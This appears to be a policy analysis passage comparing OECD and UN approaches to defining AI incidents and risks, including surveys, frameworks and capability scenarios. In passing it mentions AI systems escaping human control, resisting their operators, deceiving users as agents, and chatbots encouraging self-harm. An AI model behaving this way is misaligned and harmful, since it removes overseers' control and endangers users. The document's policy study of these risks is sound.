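The OECD partly corrects for this by measuring incidents as a share of all news about AI. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a January talk by the monitor's developers, reported that this share was stable, and by December the OECD said it had fallen. This is evidence against reading the rising total as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. But the share can fall just because companies announce more products, so it does not measure the risk of using AI either.

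A single entry can also cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries covered two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. One of the 2025 entries drew on an OpenAI statement about its users.

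Where the monitor's entries are accurate, they still establish a minimum for how much harm has occurred. They also show which subjects the press is following. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses them for this second purpose, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking which ones gain or lose coverage, though the harm in a theme may not fall when its coverage does.

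### Future harms and harms spread across society

Incidents cover only harm that has already happened. The OECD partly addresses this limit by also defining hazards, and it writes that AI-related risks count as hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents. A chatbot that could help a terrorist make a pathogen is therefore within scope before anyone tries to use it that way, and so in principle is an AI system that might escape human control.

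The weakness is the word "plausibly", for which the OECD gives no threshold. It explains risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but it grades hazards only by how bad the result would be. On 1 December 2026 the monitor listed all of these as hazards:

- a warning from a British regulator that AI could soon weaken the encryption that banks rely on
- a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values
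- a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit.

A bank's security team might act on the first of these hazards. The monitor describes the second as speculative, and the third is a product announcement with some engineering risks. A count of hazards weights all three equally. It also omits dangers that nobody has written about, which may include flaws known only to a developer. The OECD relies on separate, forward-looking reports to judge which future risks deserve priority.

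Harm spread thinly across a society is difficult to report as an incident. The definitions allow for it, since they include harm to communities, and the OECD mentions social division and the erosion of cultural values as possible effects of AI. But an incident report has to identify an event and a system that helped cause it. If people come to trust the news less, for example, nobody can say when the change began or which of many recommendation algorithms was responsible.

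It is unclear whether job losses count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition. In its 2023 launch article, the OECD gave rising unemployment in some sectors as an example of an AI incident, but the definition it published in 2024 mentions labour rights and not jobs. An employer who lawfully replaces staff with software breaches nobody's labour rights, so the layoffs would count only if they amounted to harm to a community, and officials might disagree about whether they did.

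The monitor sometimes records this kind of harm if a journalist has reported it. One entry from 1 December, which the monitor labels an incident, describes data centres in the United States that take over farmland, pollute water and raise farmers' energy costs. The monitor counts this entry once, just as it counts an entry about faked photographs of two South Korean actors on a date.

Calling a gradual change a hazard can help a little, because an official can then record it before the damage is measurable. The classification does not show how large the damage is or who caused it.

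### Why member states wanted common terms

The OECD started from harm because it was preparing for laws on reporting AI incidents and wanted to agree on terms before they took effect. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) traces the work to a note that OECD staff presented to member states' delegates in November 2022. In it, the staff argued that the time was right because several jurisdictions were already proposing ways to report AI incidents. The main example was the EU's draft AI Act, which would require companies to report serious incidents.

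Without shared definitions, one country might count near misses while another counts only injuries. Their figures would not be comparable, and a regulator might not recognise a failure that had already occurred abroad.

The 2022 draft definition covered harm to people, property and the environment, and violations of human rights. By 2024 the OECD had added critical infrastructure, communities, and labour and intellectual property rights. It also aligned its definition of a serious incident with the one in the EU's draft. The expert group's co-chairs included officials from the European Commission, the White House and NIST, who helped write terms they might later have to apply.

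The OECD also wanted to leave countries free to follow their own laws, which makes incidents harder to compare internationally. For example, one country may classify an attack on an election as disruption of infrastructure, while another may classify it as harm to a community.

### The common reporting framework

The definitions settle what counts as an incident, but not what a report should contain. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, deal with that. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the monitor, the AI Incident Database, an OECD system for classifying AI and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps. The criteria fall into eight groups, which the framework calls dimensions:

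| Dimension | Criteria | Mandatory criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity; type of harm |
| People and planet | 3 | None |
| Economic context | 4 | None |
| Data and input | 1 | None |
| AI model | 3 | None |
| Task and output | 2 | None |
| Other information | 3 | None |

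A report can describe the system's role in the incident as a direct cause, a contributing factor or a failure to act. It can also cite human error, misuse, overreliance or a breach of the law. The hospital in the earlier example would probably choose overreliance, because the second nurse accepted a bad ranking. None of the 29 criteria covers how capable the system is, although an optional one covers how much autonomy it had.

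The date, country, system name and organisation behind the system are optional in a report. This makes reporting easier for victims, who may not know which company's software harmed them. But reports without these details are of little use for comparing countries or finding that many hospitals have bought the same faulty product. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory.

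By December 2026 the framework was only partly in use. The monitor's software fills in some of the framework's fields, such as industry and affected groups, from news articles. The OECD had announced plans in 2023 to let people submit reports themselves, but was still developing the process. Its methodology page still gave the May 2024 definitions.

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting requirements only in the EU's AI Act and in laws in California and New York. New York's law takes effect in 2027. The EU's requirements cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but no one has to combine or publish the reports. The two American laws require a few frontier developers to report only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so neither would require a report about the hospital's software.

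## OECD work on future AI risks and benefits

The OECD used expert judgement to assess which dangers governments should prepare for and what they would lose by holding AI back, because governments cannot learn either from a record of incidents. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published on 14 November 2024, sets out ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities, and reviews what governments were already doing about them.

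The OECD considered extreme risks early in its work on AI's future. It held a closed workshop for experts from industry and academia as part of its "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks" initiative (OECD, 2023). By July 2023, when it announced the Expert Group on AI Futures, the OECD had wider aims. Its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) calls for policies that "maximise benefits and mitigate risk".

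### The expert group

The group's co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, head of digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery. It had grown to more than 65 members by June 2024, according to the OECD (2024).

Its members disagreed about what matters most. The September 2023 meeting included Yoshua Bengio and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but also Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation. Officials from the UK, Slovakia, Israel and the European Commission also attended.

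The attendance list includes nobody from an institution in Africa or Latin America. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), some speakers at the group's first meeting had raised a related concern and warned against making the OECD a "standard maker" and developing countries "standard takers".

### How the group chose its priorities

In August 2023 the OECD began surveying the group on 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. OECD staff had drawn these up from research, earlier events and members' suggestions. The OECD (2024) describes how members scored each item from 0 to 10 on two scales:

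- Importance was how much governments should focus on the item. Members had to weigh the size of its effects together with their probability. A score of 8 meant "among the most important issues".
- Actionability was how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, assuming that they had the political will. The OECD suggested thinking 10 to 20 years ahead.

Because importance combines size and probability, a score of 6 could describe either an unlikely catastrophe or a moderate harm that is almost certain. A later survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a separate question for how severe each risk could become. The OECD did calculate how much members disagreed about each item, so that an average score would not hide a split.

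OECD staff then sorted the items into four groups. They called important and actionable items "policy opportunities", and important but difficult ones "heightened attention needed". Easy but less important items were "nice to haves", and the rest were "not high priority". To draft scenarios for the next meeting, the staff used items in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. A filter like this can remove a grave danger because governments don't know what to do about it. Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability meant an item was difficult, not that it was low priority, and the OECD agreed.

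Some members also thought that survey respondents had given high scores to things they could easily picture, such as AI safety, and that this might explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. The OECD replied that later work would rely more on scenarios, which could help people imagine less familiar futures but would not correct the scores already given. Other members said the survey neglected the speed of change, which affects how well societies can respond. The OECD promised forecasts, and by June 2024 it was preparing an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to compare experts' estimates with those of people who have strong forecasting records.

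By then the list had shrunk slightly, to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD kept the ten most important of each for the report, which left out 28 risks. If a risk is missing from the top ten, the experts may therefore have considered it and put others first.

### The thirty priorities

The OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, a summary of the report, lists all thirty. Items in the same row of this table are not connected.

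| Benefits | Risks | Policy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Set clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Restrict or ban harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races between companies or countries | Require developers to disclose key information |
| Progress on problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Manage risks throughout an AI system's life |
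| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Reduce competitive races |
| Better information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Invest in AI safety research |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Prepare workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments that cannot keep up | Empower civil society |
| Empowered citizens | Opaque systems and weak accountability | Prevent excessive concentration of power |
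| Transparent, accountable institutions | Worse inequality | Target policies at specific benefits |

The OECD does not list loss of control as a separate risk. The closest entry is misaligned objectives, which the OECD illustrates with software that reviews job applications and repeats past discrimination. It says misalignment could have "possible catastrophic consequences" as AI becomes more autonomous. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper also links bias to alignment, but it has a separate section on loss of control.

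Several other entries combine everyday and extreme harms in the same way. The entry on concentration of power ranges from a few companies dominating AI research to possible "subjugation". The surveillance entry covers facial recognition and, in extreme cases, authoritarian rule. The entry on critical systems includes a wrong diagnosis and the collapse of financial markets.

One practical reason to group harms by cause is that alignment research may help with both a biased hiring program and a system that resists its operators. But a minister who reads "misaligned objectives" cannot tell how many of the experts were concerned about the risk of catastrophe, or how seriously they took it.

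The experts disagreed about how much attention to give artificial general intelligence (AGI). At the June 2024 meeting, several wanted a dedicated workstream on it, including the danger that humans would struggle to keep control of it. Several others thought AGI already received too much attention. One said that large technology companies often drove the discussion to help secure funding, and another wanted to start with the risks that had the best evidence. The co-chairs proposed studying the disagreement over loss of control so that policymakers could understand each side. A group like this may need a broad heading to reach agreement. At a meeting in November 2024, one expert suggested publishing the spread of members' opinions instead of relying on consensus.

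The ten risks do not include job losses either, although the OECD mentions displacement in its advice on preparing workers. None of the ten headings is about biological weapons, military AI or AI's own use of energy and water. The OECD does mention energy among the benefits, because AI could help people use less of it.

### Benefits, risks and policy in one document

If an assessment includes benefits, losing one counts as a harm. Suppose a regulator can delay hospital software by a year to test it further. The tests would prevent 20 deaths from faulty advice, but the software would have saved 30 other patients in that year. Someone who counts only risks will favour the delay, but someone who also counts benefits will not, unless the tests can be done faster. An incident database would not include the 30 deaths, because no AI system was involved in them.

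The lists also include issues that AI could either improve or worsen. Inequality appears under both benefits and risks, because AI could raise farm yields in poorer countries or mainly help people who are already rich. Better jobs are listed as a benefit, but the OECD warns in the same entry that employers could use AI to monitor staff and undermine labour rights. For such issues, it is useful to ask who gets the technology and under what rules.

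The benefits and risks the OECD lists are still hard to weigh against each other. The OECD cites estimates that AI could raise global GDP by 1% to 7% by 2033, but there is no comparable figure for lost trust in the media. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. A simple comparison works badly for irreversible harm, because no later growth would compensate people for a permanent catastrophe.

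Another difference is that the OECD proposes policy actions, while a scientific synthesis such as the International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations. The OECD wants governments to ban some uses of AI and to make developers disclose how they built and tested their models. Evidence alone cannot settle whether governments should do these things. The expert group made a similar point about thresholds for AI risk, saying that researchers can estimate how large a risk is, but that how much risk to tolerate is a question of values.

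On the day the OECD published its report, Bengio presented a draft of the International AI Safety Report to the expert group. The OECD (2025) records that the experts discussed the need for a "clear separation" between reports on the science of advanced AI and reports on policy responses. The OECD's own report combines the two, which helps ministers make decisions but makes it harder for a government that dislikes the recommendations to accept the risk assessment.

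Some of the recommendations are also not very specific. "Mitigate competitive race dynamics" and "prevent excessive power concentration" mostly restate two of the ten risks as aims. The OECD suggests some means, such as global safety standards and fair competition, but competing countries would have to agree on the standards.

### Foreseen harm and recorded harm

The OECD sets the scope of AI risk in two ways. Its incident work records particular harms and hazards, while its 2024 report covers the risks and benefits that experts consider most important for the future, whether or not they have already occurred.

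Some subjects fit both approaches. Companies have already scrapped discriminatory hiring software, and the experts expected misaligned systems to do more damage as they became more autonomous. Others fit only one. A race between AI companies would be hard to capture in an incident report before someone released an unsafe product, because the race itself is not an event. A faked photograph of an actress is a clear incident, but too small to be a global priority by itself.

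The incident monitor misses harm that journalists don't report, whereas a panel of experts can misjudge the future or overlook problems that none of its members has experienced. This difference is a reason to use both. Participants in the November 2024 meeting suggested using the OECD's data, including its tracking of incidents and hazards, to spot emerging trends early.

### The capability indicators

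In June 2025 the OECD published a test version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with people in nine areas:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking, which include judging one's own reasoning
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- physical manipulation
- robotic intelligence.

Each of the OECD's AI indicators has a five-level scale, with level 5 equivalent to human ability. The OECD put the AI of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale. More than 50 outside experts worked on the indicators over five years.

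A rating gives the highest level at which the best AI performs reliably. Experts used their judgement where good tests did not exist, as for creativity and social interaction. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that good tests were missing in these areas and that some scales compare AI with average people while others compare it with experts.

The indicators come from an OECD project on AI and skills and are mainly meant to help governments think about work and education. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* applies them to occupations and finds that AI is closest to the abilities needed for routine information processing and administrative work.

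The OECD's capability scales are less suitable for judging danger. The OECD suggests that governments could use level 5 on every scale as a benchmark for AGI and then weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence instead of conjecture. But AI does not need to match humans at everything to cause serious harm. A system that cannot pick up a cup may still find flaws in a bank's software. Reliability is also the wrong standard for misuse, because a hacker can succeed with a tool that fails 99 times out of 100, while an employer needs software that works nearly every time.

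The ratings also become outdated quickly. The OECD set them in November 2024 and planned a first update for early 2026. In 2025, AI systems solved 20% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, up from 2%.

### Scenarios to 2030

The figures on FrontierMath come from Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper published in February 2026. They use the indicators to describe four ways in which AI could develop:

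| Scenario | What the best AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About the same as in 2025; completes coding tasks that take an expert 4 hours, at least half the time |
| Progress slows | Completes coding tasks that take an expert 2 days, at least half the time |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks, but its robots still mostly lag behind people |

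Each scenario has variants. One variant of the fastest scenario is superintelligence, which would exceed the most capable humans at most or all tasks. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts, including Russell and Bengio. They concluded that all four scenarios were plausible but did not assign probabilities because of the uncertainty. The four are not necessarily equally likely. The experts' expectations matched the two middle scenarios, although some also considered a stall or superintelligence plausible.

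The paper is much narrower in scope than the 2024 report. It describes what AI might be able to do, but not who would benefit or be harmed. It discusses regulation, investment and ownership as factors that could speed up or slow down progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also considers whether AI remains controllable, how widely people use it, what happens to jobs and whether countries cooperate.

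The narrower scope was partly deliberate. Rossi had proposed in June 2024 making the expert group's work "narrow, deep, and unique", and members wanted to avoid duplicating the new AI safety institutes. In November they discussed two sets of scenarios, one for capabilities and another for effects on areas such as healthcare, children and energy. One expert argued for understanding the technology first. The capability scenarios then contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to a notice in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

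### The economic mandate and the AI Principles

The 2024 report covers both benefits and risks, which fits the OECD's wider work. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page describes its AI Principles as the first standard from an intergovernmental organisation to promote "innovative and trustworthy AI". An organisation with both aims has a reason to study benefits as well as risks. The concept note included both before any expert had filled in the survey, so the experts' scores did not lead to the decision to cover benefits.

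Much of the OECD's other work on AI is economic. It has estimated how much AI could raise productivity in the G7 economies over ten years. The OECD (2026) also publishes an index that measures countries' AI capabilities and their progress in implementing its Recommendation on AI, the legal text that contains the Principles. The capability indicators' focus on jobs comes from the Recommendation's emphasis on understanding how AI affects the job market and from the OECD's experience of comparing skills across countries, both of which the OECD cites as reasons for building the indicators.

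The link between the mandate and the choice of risks is less certain. Readers would expect an economic organisation to cover productivity, inequality and market power, and surveillance and accountability fit the aim of trustworthy AI. But the experts also shaped the list through their suggestions and scores, and a different group could have chosen ten other risks under the same Principles.

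## The UN report Governing AI for Humanity

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose terms of reference required a balance of regions. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report covers all kinds of AI, its benefits and risks, its military and civilian uses, and the shortage of institutions able to deal with any of these.

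### The mandate and the members

The UN Secretary-General first proposed a high-level advisory body on AI in 2020. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They had 12 months, and their first report was due within ten weeks.

The terms of reference, annexed to the final report, concern governance. The first report was to analyse options for governing AI internationally. The second could make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timing of a new international agency. The terms did not include a risk assessment as such, or limit the work to any class of AI. The members therefore had to decide how much to write about risk to support their proposals about institutions. They also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national,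 regional, and industry prerogatives".

The members held very different views about AI. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the group with Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's state secretary for AI. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; Abeba Birhane, known for research on bias in training data; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on existential risk. All served in a personal capacity. They describe the final text as a majority consensus that no member has to endorse in full, so readers cannot tell from it what any one member thought about a particular risk.

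Donors paid for the work. The governments among them, including those of the UK, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, were all from high-income countries.

### Benefits, risks and missing institutions

The Advisory Body takes its definition of AI from the OECD, so its scope includes loan-scoring programs as well as chatbots. The report begins with benefits AI could bring, such as better flood forecasts, more efficient energy grids and access to tools that only large companies could previously afford. A footnote adds that subject experts should rigorously check claims about AI's benefits.

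*Governing AI for Humanity* then explains why the gains may reach few people. It cites an analysis of grants from mostly American foundations for AI projects that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Only 10% of these grants went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. By a rough measure, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country.

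For this reason the Advisory Body treats weak governance as part of the problem. It describes three gaps:

- Representation. Most countries have no part in the main international initiatives on AI.
- Coordination. Separate initiatives may produce incompatible rules, and UN agencies each deal with their own field. The UN and related organisations had 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Another 23 instruments were binding and might apply to AI, but lawyers would first have to work out how.
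- Implementation. Countries agree to principles without having the money, skills or accountability to carry them out. The Advisory Body estimates that building up AI capacity would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, and believes that no existing global fund is large enough.

Including these gaps changes what counts as a risk. Suppose hospitals in two countries buy the same faulty software for ranking emergency patients. In one, a regulator hears about the first injury and orders a correction. The other has no regulator, so patients keep getting hurt. An assessment of the software alone would give both hospitals the same result.

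The diagnosis that global institutions are missing also serves the UN's interests, since the obvious remedy is to create some. *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Kaye, 2024) observed that the advisory body was claiming a role as well as analysing governance. That is a reason to examine its proposals carefully, although the gaps it identified are easy enough to check.

### The vulnerability-based approach

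The Advisory Body sorts risks by who or what could be harmed. Its method has five steps:

1. Give up on a complete list. The members call a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and both the technology and its uses change quickly.
2. Change the question. A conventional list names what the risk is, such as a "risk to safety". The Advisory Body asks who is at risk and where, and who should be accountable.
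3. Sort the answers into four groups: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.
4. Work out what a vulnerable group needs. For children, experts consulted by the Advisory Body suggested impact assessments before schools or companies use an AI system, strict privacy rules and a ban on using children as subjects for AI experiments.
5. Repeat the exercise as people's circumstances and the technology change.

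The four groups appear in a part of the report called Box 4:

| Who or what could be harmed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Manipulation, surveillance, autonomous weapons, predictive policing, loss of access to jobs or housing |
| Politics and society | Discrimination, disinformation, terrorism, less trust in courts and elections, loss of cultural diversity |
| Economy | Concentrated power, dependence on foreign or dominant technology, unstable financial systems, underuse and overuse of AI |
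| Environment | Excessive use of energy, water and minerals |

Software that scores loan applications fits in two of these groups, because an unfair refusal limits one person's opportunities and a pattern of refusals discriminates against a community. The approach also makes it harder to forget the environment, which has its own group despite having only one entry.

The report's "fool's errand" remark is less persuasive than its method. Few people want a list that will hold for all time, and Box 4 is itself a list of 21 entries. The method is useful because it prompts readers to look for victims whom engineers might not think of.

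Box 4 groups risks by who is at risk, which works less well for a danger that would affect everyone. It has no entry for loss of control over an AI system. The closest is "loss of human autonomy", which appears beside manipulation and surveillance and seems to mean losing the freedom to choose. If an AI system escaped human control, the whole population might be at risk, so asking who is at risk would do little to help a government set priorities. The method also provides no way to compare harms. A faked photograph and a terrorist attack both belong under politics and society, with no indication of which is worse.

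In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, her April 2024 response to the interim report, AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson asked the Advisory Body to be consistent in attributing legal and moral agency to the people who develop, deploy or use AI. The final report partly meets this request by adding the question of who should be accountable for each risk to the interim version of the method.

### Underuse as a risk

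Box 4 lists "underuse of AI" as a risk to the economy, immediately before overuse. An example would be a clinic that misses a cancer because it lacks access to software that could have detected it.

The Advisory Body changed its explanation for missed uses of AI, or at least its emphasis, between 2023 and 2024. The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (December 2023) attributed them to "an excess of caution". It gave the example of education, where worries about privacy might keep useful software from some of the hundreds of millions of students who lack good teaching materials. By September 2024, the body blamed a lack of trust, too little capacity and ineffective governance. The cause matters because excessive caution is an argument for looser rules, while a shortage of computers and skills is an argument for funding.

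A survey for the final report gives some support to the second explanation. In August 2024, 121 experts rated how much AI was already helping in various fields, from 1 (no benefit) to 5 (a transformative benefit). The average rating for scientific discovery was 3.31 in high- and upper-middle-income countries and 2.08 in poorer ones. The survey asked only about positive effects, so it cannot show whether the benefits outweighed the harms in either group.

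### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The Advisory Body drew on a survey of experts as well as its members' opinions about risk. At its request, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran the survey, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. They rated, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months".

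Some of the results were:

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
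| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |

The Western group, one of the UN's regional groups, includes western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and a few other countries. "Unintended autonomous actions" covers loss of human control and deception by AI agents, but not autonomous weapons. The only harm that worried fewer people was unplanned interactions between AI systems, such as trading programs that cause a market crash.

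The ranking depends heavily on the 18-month horizon, which ended in November 2025. An expert who thought that AI would probably escape human control in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". Disinformation was a more immediate worry, with an American presidential election less than six months away. The 42% figure therefore does not show that experts considered loss of control unlikely, or less serious than disinformation, over the longer term. It also does not measure how many experts feared a catastrophe within 18 months, because the category includes fairly minor events, such as an AI assistant that misleads its user.

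The question was also worded in terms of change, so someone who thought discrimination by AI was already terrible but not getting worse had a reason to give it a low score.

The choice of experts may have mattered too. The technology envoy's office built the invitation list from its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, including people who had taken part in the Advisory Body's "deep dives", which were expert sessions on particular subjects. Peace and security had three sessions, more than any other subject. Others covered children, gender, human rights and the environment, but none was titled AI safety or loss of control. People tend to worry about the problems they work on, so a list built this way could easily push armed conflict and human rights up the ranking.

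About three-quarters of respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology, while 36% had technical expertise in training or developing AI. Including more technical experts might not have changed the overall level of concern much, since their concern averaged 3.95 and everyone else's averaged 4.00. But an engineer who builds chatbots may know no more about loss of control than a lawyer does, and the United Nations report does not say how many respondents had studied loss of control.

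While the survey was open, the office tried to correct one imbalance by inviting more experts from regions that such discussions often neglect. In the end, half of the respondents came from the Western group. The other half was still uneven, with 67 people from Africa but only 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe. The United States had 72 respondents and China had 14.

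### Who was missing from earlier initiatives

The report's best-known figures concern representation. The Advisory Body looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI Principles
- the G20's AI principles
- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty
- a statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit.

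Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States took part in all seven. Another 118 countries took part in none, including 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every country in the Western group took part in at least one.

The first figure is weaker evidence of exclusion than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was open only to the G7, so at most seven countries could have been in all of them. The figure of 118 is better evidence, but it depends on which initiatives were counted. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives and the UN's own, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which many of the 118 countries had helped to adopt.

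The members use these figures to argue for a wide scope. They write that if most countries are absent, this may affect how assessments are "scoped, resourced and conducted". They list subjects that some regions considered priorities but the major initiatives had neglected: training data, access to computing power, help with building AI capacity, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict.

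This argument is strong for armed conflict, because the Bletchley summit barely mentioned military AI. It is weaker for discrimination, because the Bletchley Declaration listed bias and fairness among its most important issues and the Council of Europe's treaty is about human rights.

In the Pulse Check survey, experts outside the Western group were somewhat more concerned than Western experts about discrimination (by 0.20 points) and armed conflict (0.17). The difference was larger for unintended autonomous actions (0.34) and largest for wrong information from AI in critical fields such as medicine (0.35). The Advisory Body cites the survey as evidence that regions see risks differently, but its list of neglected subjects includes neither of these last two risks. Loss of control ranked last in the Western group and second to last elsewhere, but experts from elsewhere were more worried about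 it, despite its reputation as a preoccupation of rich countries.

One argument for including more countries is that people affected by AI have a claim to help decide how governments assess it, even if they would choose the same subjects to assess. This argument does not depend on any survey.

### Military AI

The Advisory Body discusses AI in warfare and policing separately, in Box 3. Unlike the UK's discussion paper, Box 3 covers armed forces' own use of AI, including arms races and a lower threshold for starting a conflict. The Advisory Body also worries that soldiers who rely on AI may break the rules of war that require them to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep force proportionate.

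*Governing AI for Humanity* takes an unusually firm position on weapons. It says that "kill decisions should not be automated" and calls for a clear ban on relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. At the time, 120 states supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called on states to finish negotiating one by 2026, and the report urges governments to do so. It also wants states to require legal and technical reviews from weapons manufacturers, share testing methods, and keep military AI away from criminals and terrorists, including when armies retire old systems.

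The report covers military AI, but its institutional proposals are narrower. The Advisory Body recommends a small AI office within the UN Secretariat to follow up the report, and says the office should focus on civilian uses, which leaves military AI largely outside its scope. The members do not explain this limit. One plausible reason is that the UN already has an office for disarmament, and the terms of reference required the members to respect existing UN structures. Another is that powerful states might have rejected an office that tried to examine their weapons.

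### What changed after the interim report

The Advisory Body had published its interim report on 21 December 2023 (United Nations, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles*, 2023). It then consulted widely for several months, and the report's scope changed in three main ways.

First, the members organised the risks in the final report around vulnerability, meaning the people AI could harm. This had been one of three angles in the interim report, along with the technical limits of AI and the ways people use or misuse it. The original grouping by vulnerability had six categories. The members moved two of them, "groups" and "values and norms", into politics and society. They also split up "(eco)systems", which had combined climate damage with financial instability. The environment became a separate group, and financial stability moved to the economy.

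Second, the final report covers military AI in much more detail. The interim report had already called autonomous targeting of people a red line, but it included little about how states might enforce one. Most of the proposals in Box 3, such as reviews by weapons manufacturers, were new.

Third, the most extreme risks moved out of the discussion of risk. In the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body mentioned "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" and a possible existential threat, but noted that experts disagreed about how to assess it. It also warned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and that nobody could rule out a rogue AI escaping control. It proposed a global capacity to monitor such dangers and respond to emergencies, possibly using "off-switches".

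The final report's section on risks no longer discusses an existential threat. The report mentions extinction later, as a fear some people expressed during the consultations. It presents uncontrollable AI mainly as a development that might one day justify a stronger institution, and it includes the proposal for an emergency capacity in a list of things a future agency could do.

### The proposed scientific panel

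The first of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations was to create an international scientific panel on AI. Its 30 to 50 members would serve in a personal capacity for an initial period of three to five years. States could nominate candidates, and experts could nominate themselves.

It would produce three kinds of report:

- an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties
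- quarterly digests on how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals
- occasional reports on emerging issues, especially new risks and gaps in governance.

The panel would mostly collect and explain other people's research. The Advisory Body wanted it to build on existing work, including the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, but to cover far more. Its subjects could include farming, trade, education and energy, and international law would guide which risks it treated as relevant. Relying on international law favours harms that already have a body of law, such as discrimination, over the risk of machines resisting their operators, which few treaties address.

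The other six recommendations were a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and sharing computing power, a global fund, a framework for training data, and the AI office.

### Whether breadth crowds out severe risks

A report that covers jobs, farming, children and war may leave too little room for dangers that could kill millions of people. Apollo Research, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made a related point about the interim report. In a submission of March 2024, Apollo Research's *Interim Report* (2024), it praised the Advisory Body's detailed work on institutions but asked for a UN AI Observatory with a more technical job. The observatory would do three things:

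- improve the science of testing AI models, including after developers update them or give them new abilities such as internet access
- share results between national AI safety institutes, including tests for loss of control and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- track incidents and near misses, so that countries could respond quickly to a catastrophic weakness.

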